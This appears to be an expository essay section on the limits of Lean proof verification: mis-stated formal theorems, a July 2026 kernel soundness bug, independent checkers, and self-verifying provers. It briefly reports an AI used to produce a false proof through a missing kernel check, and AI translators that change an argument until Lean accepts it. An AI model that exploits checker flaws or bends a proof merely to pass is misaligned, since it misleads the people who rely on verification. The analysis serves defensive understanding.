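The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because it can have a correct proof. A formal version of Safe that left out one of the gates might be easy to prove.

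Of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that had Lean code, Xena estimates that around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For example, one paper's stated main result is Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Checking the statement can also be a large task. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed just to state that theorem take about 5,600 lines.

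*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out a different mismatch, between a written proof and its Lean translation. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal theorem is still proved, but its proof doesn't show that the written argument is correct. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the argument, but much less to a program that only needs to know whether Safe is true.

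#### Errors in the checker

In July 2026 the kernel itself failed. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. The proof exploited a missing check, without which the kernel could be made to accept any statement. The fault was in the program, not in the logical rules it was supposed to follow, and Lean's developers fixed it within hours of receiving a report.

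A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) takes this as evidence against relying on independent checkers, and reports no known case in which one caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the report. The latest version would have rejected the proof, so the second checker was useful only to people who kept it up to date. Lean (2026) likewise recommended that users who might receive malicious proofs update both programs.

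Lean also has a tool, Comparator, that runs untrusted code in an isolated environment, rechecks the proof outside that environment and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. According to Lean's manual, this works only if the trusted statement is correct and the isolation is secure. Duclaux and colleagues use Lean to check their results about programs that read each other's code. Lean's kernel has checked every outcome they report, and where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, the formal theorem includes that condition.

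#### Who checks the checker?

If Lean's rules are consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem Lean can't prove that they are. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes an earlier consistency proof that had to assume ZFC and the existence of any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. That proof doesn't directly apply to the current version of Lean, which has new features. One of them is nested inductive types, a way of defining data structures. The bug of July 2026 was in the code that handles these types.

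Lean can still prove that a program follows Lean's rules correctly, since this is a different claim from the rules being consistent. Carneiro has written a checker for Lean in Lean itself and verified parts of it. This verification has already exposed one bug in the kernel. The checker also had the July bug, because its code for these data structures was copied from the official kernel. De Moura says completing the verification would have revealed the bug.

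An older project extended this kind of trust through a series of checkers. *A self-verifying theorem prover* starts with a Level 1 checker simple enough for people to inspect, and builds up to Level 11, which accepts much shorter proofs. To trust a higher level, it is enough to prove that every sentence that level accepts also has a Level 1 proof. Löb's theorem allows this because the claim is only that a proof exists, not that the sentence is true, so the checkers can become faster without using weaker and weaker axioms. People take the final step, from "this has a Level 1 proof" to "this is true", because they have examined Level 1 and believe its rules. A program that had to justify that step by a proof in the same system would face the Löbian obstacle again.
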